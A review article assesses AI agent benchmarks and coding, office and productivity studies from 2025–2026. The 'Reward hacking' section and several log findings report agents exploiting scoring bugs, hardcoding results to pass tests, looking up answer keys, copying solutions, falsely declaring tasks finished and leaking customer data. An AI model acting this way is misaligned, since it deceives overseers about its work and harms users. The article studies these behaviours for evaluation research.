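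The leaderboard's maintainers deleted the 24 tasks. The highest accuracy among the 13 agents they list is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the 26 remaining tasks, according to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, corrected the tasks instead and ran three 2025 models on the original and corrected versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
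|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original differences between the models' scores were small enough to be noise, which suggests the benchmark could no longer distinguish these models. Cuadron and colleagues put the highest achievable score on the original benchmark at about 70%. Some of the improvement probably comes from clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer. Even so, GPT-5's original score of 45% largely reflected errors in the answer key, so it was poor evidence that agents fail most customer-service jobs.

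Lenient tasks raise the scores of agents that do little, and tasks with wrong answer keys lower the scores of agents that follow the rules carefully, so the two kinds of fault don't cancel out.

### One leaderboard for nine benchmarks

Agent makers generally test their own products with their own scaffolds, so their scores are hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues, in a project based at Princeton, tried to fix this with shared testing software that runs any agent on any of nine benchmarks, records its costs and keeps the full log. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. In October 2025 the team reported 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total.

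Scaffolds made a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of programming tasks, a scaffold written for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons, and on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, a specialized scaffold won 9 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so the choice of scaffold could decide which company's model appeared to be ahead. Running GPT-5 with SeeAct on that benchmark cost $171, and running Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use cost $1,577, for accuracies two percentage points apart. (Both the model and the scaffold differ there, so the scaffold can't take all the blame for the bill.)

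The result that attracted most attention was about reasoning effort, meaning how much a model writes to itself before it acts. More effort brought no gain in accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would still come out level or worse, so the finding is better read as showing no consistent benefit than as evidence of harm. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also just 4,096 tokens, perhaps 3,000 words, which isn't much for a task with dozens of steps.

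The logs were more informative than the scores. The team used a language-model tool to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviors, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent on AssistantBench, a web research test, found the official answer online, either in the benchmark's data set or in a paper. Some agents on the scientific benchmarks wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

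Some of the failures in the logs were also partly excusable. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers because of low confidence. Such a run correctly scores zero under the benchmark's rules, but a user might well prefer a cautious agent to one that guesses.

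A year later, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalyzed the leaderboard's data, which had by then grown to 29,923 runs. They asked whether its rankings would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds. (They call this "reliability", in the statistician's sense, but it concerns the stability of a ranking and not whether an agent does its job every time.) Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models, it is

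r = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(model × task)/t + V(rest)/(s·t)],

where each V is a variance, s is the number of scaffolds and t the number of tasks. V(model × scaffold) is large when some models suit one scaffold and others suit another. Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms toward zero but leaves that one alone. If V(model × scaffold) is four times V(model) and there are two scaffolds, r can never exceed one third, however many tasks the designers write.

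For complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, the figure was between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks. For models alone it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Online-Mind2Web had the lowest value for models, 0.148, and an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks had just two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are rough, but the overall difference between systems and models is large. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide for choosing between complete agents, but a much weaker guide to which company has the better model. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the figure for models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

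### Reward hacking

Some of the behavior in those logs was reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing what the task intended. The agent's actions are aimed at the score, unlike when an agent passes a lenient test by luck.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, describes increasingly clear cases of models from several developers getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. The models don't seem to have misunderstood what users wanted, because when METR asked them about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed awareness that users wouldn't want them. Instructions don't always help either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a test in which the rate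 of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Cheating is easy to notice when it produces an impossibly high score, but not when it turns a failure into an ordinary pass, which raises the average as much as an honest success. Such cheating also matters outside benchmarks, because a programmer who tells an agent to make all the tests pass has set up the same kind of grader.

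Benchmark designers can protect the grader and read the logs, and some now do both. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results. The agent under test has no access to the final test data, a separate agent calculates the score, and a third inspects every run for gaming. The designers compared the third agent's judgments with human judgments. They also report their work against Zhu and colleagues' checklist, and say the main item still missing is a comparison with human researchers.

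### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Answers in a model's training data can also raise an agent's score, even when no one intends to cheat. This is called contamination, and the most important case is SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of coding agents throughout 2025.

The benchmark's 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the code still works. The original repairs are public, so models may have been trained on them. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, had rated this contamination risk as high and noted that most of the tasks are simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

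In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had produced by having engineers weed out bad tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that lowers scores and one that raises them.

One problem is that the tests reject correct work. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three repairs but the description mentions only one. The 59.4% applies only to tasks selected because a strong model struggled with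 them, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. This is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, which is given on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that later versions of the software had it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For certain tasks, each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. The 31 tasks alone are worth about six points, roughly as much as the best published score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't say how many points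 came from memory in total, and it's probably impossible to determine.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Most of the broken ones are too strict or too vague, but 4% to 9% of all the tasks have tests that an incomplete repair can pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound one scores 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses, memory or copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Epoch AI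 prevents this in its own tests by deleting the later history and cutting off internet access.

Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly for the models it retested, so some of its earlier results had understated what they could do.

### What a score can still establish

If we know what share of a benchmark's tasks is faulty, we can calculate a range for an agent's true success rate on the sound tasks, even without knowing whether the faults helped or hurt its score. Let f be the faulty share and S the agent's overall score. If the agent passed every faulty task, its success rate on the sound ones is (S − f)/(1 − f). If it failed them all, the rate is S/(1 − f), capped at 100%. For SWE-bench Verified, with a best score of 80.9% and 16% of tasks flawed, the range is about 77% to 96%, leaving contamination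 aside. That still supports the claim that 2025's agents could produce repairs that passed the tests for most of these bugs. For τ-bench, with a score of 58.8% and 48% of tasks flawed, the range is 21% to 100%, so before its correction the benchmark supported hardly any claim about how good an airline agent was.

Large differences between agents tested under identical conditions are also meaningful even when the scores contain considerable error. Operator completed 184 of the Online-Mind2Web tasks and SeeAct completed 92, with the same people grading both, and no plausible number of grading mistakes would close that gap. A single success still proves that an agent can do a task, as long as it didn't cheat and the answer wasn't in its training data.

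However, an agent can pass a benchmark's tests without doing the whole job. Maintainers who reviewed passing SWE-bench solutions for METR (2026) would not have merged many of them. An average over different tasks also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task. Measuring that requires repeated runs and a stricter metric, pass^k, which is the chance that all k runs succeed. An agent that scores 60% might complete the same 60% of tasks on every attempt, or it might have a 60% chance of completing each task on any attempt. A customer could plan around the first agent much more easily.

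## Coding agents: passing tests, mergeable work and saved time

In 2025, agents were best at programming, which is also where the evidence is strongest. Researchers asked whether an agent's code passes tests, whether the project's maintainers would accept it, and whether using the agent saves anyone time. The answers can differ for the same piece of code. For example, a repair can pass every test but be too tangled for any maintainer to accept as it stands, and still save an afternoon if someone can fix it in ten minutes.

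### A month with Devin

The startup Cognition AI promoted Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. Devin takes assignments over the chat program Slack and carries them out on its own remote computer. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI, an AI research company, used it for a month and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (January 2025). The team gave it 20 jobs from their own work and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

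The first jobs went well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of a person's attention. Whitaker got a working tracker of planetary positions by sending messages from his phone. The remaining success was a set of research notes Devin wrote on building a chat bot. The code in them wasn't entirely correct, but the user only wanted the general idea.

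Devin then got stuck trying to collect 25 papers from Google Scholar. When asked to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't support this, it spent more than a day trying and made up features that don't exist. The testers counted this task as inconclusive because it was impossible. One team member worked for several hours on Devin's attempts at a new feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

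The Answer.AI team couldn't plan around these failures because they couldn't predict which jobs Devin would manage. Jobs that resembled its early successes failed in unexpected ways. Whitaker concluded that the jobs Devin could handle were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself.

Twenty jobs are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of programming work, the 95% confidence interval for Devin's success rate would run from about 3% to 38%. The jobs also weren't chosen at random. All five attempts to modify an existing project failed, and in three of them Devin couldn't handle nbdev, a tool central to Answer.AI's work. A company with more conventional software might have had more success.

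Some users judged Devin more favorably. In *Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025), a Stanford researcher who builds agents calls it "a solid step in making agents truly useful" after a month's subscription. Apart from the researcher's own systems, it was the only agent they had been able to use over multiple sessions. But they recognized the failures that Answer.AI described, and sorted them into types such as poor communication and a lack of knowledge about what the environment allows. They proposed building agents that work with a person throughout the job. Answer.AI's team had reached a similar conclusion and went back to tools that let the programmer direct the work.

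### Code that passes tests and isn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that shortens text without cutting an emoji in half. The tasks had originally taken people 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points, the agent's code passed all the tests that the human programmers had written for their own versions. The agent never saw these tests.

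METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. This is only weak evidence that work which passes the tests can't be merged. Only four of the 15 had passed, and zero out of four is compatible with a true mergeable rate as high as 60% among passing pull requests.

The four that were rejected all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. Two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to read. One of the four had an error in its main function that the tests had missed. Most of these problems were unfinished work that an experienced programmer would probably have noticed at a glance.

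METR also estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each pull request, or 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The original developers had spent 78 minutes per task. So even unmergeable code could have saved a developer about half an hour, not counting the time needed to write the instructions and find out what was wrong. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its own researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution. METR also gave the agent only one attempt, with no reviewer to point out the missing documentation.

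In March 2026, METR published a larger study that fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code, which matters because people may judge AI-written code by a different standard.

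Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR measured how often they would reject good work by mixing in 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human solution 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over small matters.

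METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers would accept 34% of an agent's work, the adjusted rate is 50%, because even perfect human work would have scored 68%. On average, the agents' test pass rate was 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate before the adjustment, and 24 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced mergeable work on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

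METR summarizes this as "roughly half" of test-passing solutions being unfit to merge, though on these averages the adjusted figure is closer to 40%. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 solutions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be about 15 points if the true value were 53%, and about 30 if it were 81%.

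Some of the study's choices favored the agents, such as having maintainers ignore missing tests, the only fault that every test-passing solution had in the earlier review. But METR also assumed, to the agents' disadvantage, that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the benchmark's tests. It made this assumption after checking a small sample and finding an exception in just one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in a considerably larger share of the benchmark, so the agents may have lost credit for some good work.

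The human solutions had also usually been revised in response to reviewers' comments, whereas the agents submitted first drafts, and dividing by 0.68 doesn't correct for that advantage. METR stresses that it is not claiming a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting or a round of feedback could solve many of the problems. It concludes that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's real problems without help.

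Newer models improved at more than passing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had similar acceptance rates, but more of Opus 4's rejected work had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in quality. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappears if the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

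### What projects accepted in practice

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Hassan, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones went in without changes. So 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted, a much better result than in either of METR's studies.

The figures probably differ mainly because a person had already looked at the work in Hassan's data. A developer who gets a bad fix from Claude Code will delete it without opening a pull request, so it never appears in the data. Hassan's figure therefore covers only work that developers and their agents chose to submit, while METR's covers whatever the agent produced. Hassan also found that developers tended to use agents for reorganizing code, documentation and tests, which carry less risk than new features.

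Acceptance also depended heavily on the product and the task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average acceptance rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot, with higher rates for documentation than for bug fixes and new features. The gap between the products doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of their code. A product that opens pull requests before anybody has checked the work will get more rejections than an equally good one that waits for its user's approval.

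*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with human ones in five projects, where almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Someone other than the pull request's author approved 35% of the agents' and 53% of the human ones, and the projects merged nearly all of the approved pull requests in both groups.

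Much of the remaining gap comes from people merging their own code. Of the human pull requests that nobody else approved, 61% were merged, usually by their own author, compared with 12% of unapproved agent pull requests. If projects had merged unapproved agent work at the human rate, the agents' overall acceptance rate would have been about 73%. The 39-point gap reflects permissions and trust as well as quality, though this doesn't show that the unapproved agent work deserved merging. In one of the projects, a code deletion stalled when it was submitted from a bot's account, but the same deletion was merged when it came from a person's. Still, Devin's 41% is hard to reconcile with the idea that it hardly ever produced anything useful.

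Even merged code can contain mistakes, since maintainers can miss them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes to its own work, so the extra mistakes didn't necessarily mean that people had to write much more code, though someone usually had to notice the mistakes.

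### Slower developers who felt faster

METR's best-known experiment of 2025 measured whether AI tools saved developers time. It tested developers using the tools, not agents working unattended, so it can't show how often an agent finishes a job alone. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code.

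Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task, so they couldn't save it for the easy ones. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in total, of about two hours each, and reported how long each took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

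The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A negative S means that AI saved time. After adjusting for how hard the developers expected each task to be, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval only just excludes zero, so the experiment is much better evidence against a large time saving than for a large slowdown.

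The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. For example, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developer believed it would have taken about 150 without AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking the results. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, which gave them an advantage over the AI. Much of what they knew about how the code should look was not written down where the AI could read it.

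The developers may have slowed down because they weren't skilled with the tools, as only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but 16 people are too few for these comparisons to rule out that explanation. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could well have saved a lot of time.

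METR's review studies help explain the slowdown. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of a set of self-contained tasks that take a person an hour. If half the attempts fail and the successful ones need another 26 minutes of repair, the agent can't save much time, particularly for someone who could have done the work quickly and doesn't know in advance which attempts will fail.

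### A second experiment that developers didn't want to join

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. It published the results in February 2026 and explained at length why it didn't trust them (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
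| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The bigger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. A growing number refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to withholding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

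Randomization can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks developers submit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 40% on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving across all tasks is 22.5%. If the developer submits only tasks with the 5% saving, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%, however many tasks it includes.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the real saving, but it couldn't be certain because other problems may have biased them in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent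 worked, had trouble reporting how long a task took. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, whatever they thought of AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, estimates an overall time saving of 6%. For tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimate is 12%, which fits METR's suspicion that people withheld the tasks that stood to gain most from AI. When TFD made a rough adjustment, assuming that half the data was missing and resembled the most favorable results in the rest, the estimated saving rose to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor AI and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

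The shift from +19% to −18% among the original developers is therefore suggestive at most. Only 10 of the 16 returned, and they were still willing to do half their work without AI. Developers' enthusiasm for AI is weak evidence that it saved them time, because those in the first trial had been wrong about whether it made them faster. But the refusals to work without AI do show that many experienced programmers had changed how they worked by the end of the year and didn't want to change back, even for pay.

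### The change at the end of 2025

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy explained to Patel why he preferred the phrase "decade of agents". He used "agent" to mean something one could hire like an employee or an intern, and he complained that such agents "just don't work". They couldn't remember what someone had told them, for instance, and weren't good enough at using a computer. In the same interview, he called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he wrote about the interview, and he pointed out that Karpathy defined the word differently.

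By January 2026, Karpathy was programming mostly by giving agents instructions in English. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In February he said that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He gave the example of a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, which an agent finished in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way.

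Karpathy's view changed a lot in four months, though less than it seems, because in October he was describing a general digital employee and in February an agent for writing code. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* reports that even in February he thought agents needed a person's "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight". His claim that they "basically didn't work before December" is better read as the view of an expert who had begun to trust agents with whole projects instead of pieces of them. It can't be literally true, because projects had already merged many agent-written changes and he was using agents daily in October.

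Willison also noticed a change at about that time. He dates it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and describes the agents as more useful "in a very noticeable way". But these are the impressions of only two experienced users, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much such tools help them.

A study by Epoch AI comes closer to a measurement. It examined changes that 41 of Codex's regular contributors merged into the tool's own public code. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each contributor and day. A total above 24 hours means that a contributor merged more work in a day than a person could have done by hand, even without sleeping.

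| Quarter | Contributor-days studied | Share worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

The first-quarter figure is based on only about two days of work, so the best baseline is the share of about 1% in the second half of 2025. That share then rose fivefold from one quarter to the next, just after the date Karpathy gives. Days worth at least 12 hours also rose from 7% to 18% over the same two quarters.

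The contributors to Codex are unusual because they work on a coding agent, presumably know how to get the most out of one, and may have had access to models before the public did. The time estimates are also uncertain, since for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. This matters less for the trend, because the same models produced the estimates for every quarter.

Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI wouldn't have built the same things. For example, an engineer may ask an agent for an elaborate testing tool that would have taken 30 hours to write by hand. This doesn't save the engineer 30 hours, because nobody would have bothered to write the tool without AI. The same problem affects METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which estimates that seven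 METR employees finished their Claude Code tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast in January 2026. The researcher responsible believes the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

### Coding agents in late 2026

Coding agents have improved greatly since these experiments. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten of them on requests drawn from 140 open-source projects and found in November that they completed 95% of requests on average when each request started from human-written code. The tasks differ from METR's, so this isn't directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% in 2025. But an agent that nearly always completes a single request is very different from the Devin that Answer.AI tried.

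The agents' weak point was checking whether code was correct. When Gupta had them carry out 20 requests in a row, each building on the last, they completed only 51%. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and if those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Telling an agent it had made a mistake and giving it one chance to fix it raised the completion rate to 59%.

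Researchers still disagree about how much time AI saves. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how inaccurate developers' estimates had been in its first trial. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that Anthropic's researchers became more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree.

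Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard tracked 718 firms that adopted coding agents. The firms wrote about 30% more lines of code but didn't resolve significantly more of the items on their task lists, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of their paper. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no bigger. Chen and Stratton didn't assign agents at random, so other changes, such as stricter approval rules after service failures, may explain part of the result.

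Code review has become a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest obstacle to delivering software, though the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in that answer. The survey also found that 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

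## Office work, freelance projects and running a shop

Most office work, unlike code, can't be tested by running it, so a benchmark's designers must decide what counts as a good sales quote or floor plan, and who should judge it. In 2025 their choices led to very different results. Experts rated nearly half of the best model's work on OpenAI's GDPval at least as good as a professional's, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, released the same fall, completed 2.5% of the projects.

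The tests differ in how detailed the instructions are, how large the job is, what the agent has to produce, who judges the result and whether partly finished work earns any credit.

### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project management and chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues, and the agent can message them for information missing from its instructions. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, human resources, administration and finance.

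Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. In one programming task, for example, the grader checks whether the agent has downloaded a project's code, built the program and started it as a server. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, but the researchers also calculate a score with partial credit:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0).

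An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 37.5% on that task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best 2025 result, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average partial score of 39.3%, for about $4 per task. The two percentages imply that it earned, on average, only about 26% of the available points on the tasks it failed.

The failure rate matches the roughly 70% that Marcus quoted in August 2025 as evidence against agents. Some of the failures, however, had little to do with office work. Agents using the main scaffold, which read web pages as text, often couldn't close a welcome message that covered the document site. A scaffold that used images had less trouble with the message but was more likely to get lost in complicated pages.

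Other failures are harder to excuse. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave a different user that person's name. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, although most people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because AI developers have focused on programming, which has plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private. They didn't have people attempt the tasks, so there is no human success rate to compare with the 30%.

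### Customers who leave things out

Most of TheAgentCompany's instructions are clear enough for a human worker to follow. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) measured how agents perform when instructions are unclear. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service. Their benchmark has 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right team or spotting an invalid combination of products in a price quote. Agents work with the invented records of two companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers.

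In the single-turn version, the agent receives a complete request and answers it. In the multi-turn version, a language model plays a user who reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what it needs. Averaged over the two companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both versions, with the success rates below. OpenAI's o1 narrowly beat it in the multi-turn version at the consumer company, scoring 30.4%.

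| Company's customers | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 54.1% | 35.1% |
| Consumers | 58.3% | 30.0% |

From single-turn to multi-turn tasks, the success rate fell by 19 points at one company and 28 at the other. The paper's abstract gives a fall from 58% to 35%, but that compares the single-turn result for one company with the multi-turn result for the other. The drop was largest on tasks that follow a fixed business procedure. At the consumer company, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 90% of these tasks when it had all the details and on 40% when it had to ask for them. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of its failed conversations and found that in nine it never got all the information it needed. The simulated user was at fault in only one.

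Some of the low scores are partly due to the grading. For questions about company knowledge, the grader scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses credit.

The benchmark also tested whether agents would give away confidential information, such as another customer's phone number. With the standard instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4% of these requests in the single-turn test. When the researchers explicitly told it to refuse such requests, it refused 24%, and its success rate on two kinds of ordinary customer request fell from 39% to 33%. A company could hardly let such an agent talk to customers unsupervised, even if it did everything else perfectly.

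### Blind comparisons with professionals

For GDPval, OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and had them turn their own work into tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the full set of 1,320 tasks and reports tests of models on 220 of them. In one task, the agent does the work of an account manager at a medical equipment maker who has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to produce the quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

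Experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from the model and the professional, and judged which was better or called a tie. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time, the best result in the study. GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of the time.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because some models have a recognizable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of cases. Random disagreement like this pulls every score toward 50%, because a grader who chose at random would pick the model half the time. It therefore probably inflates the scores of models that are well below 50%.

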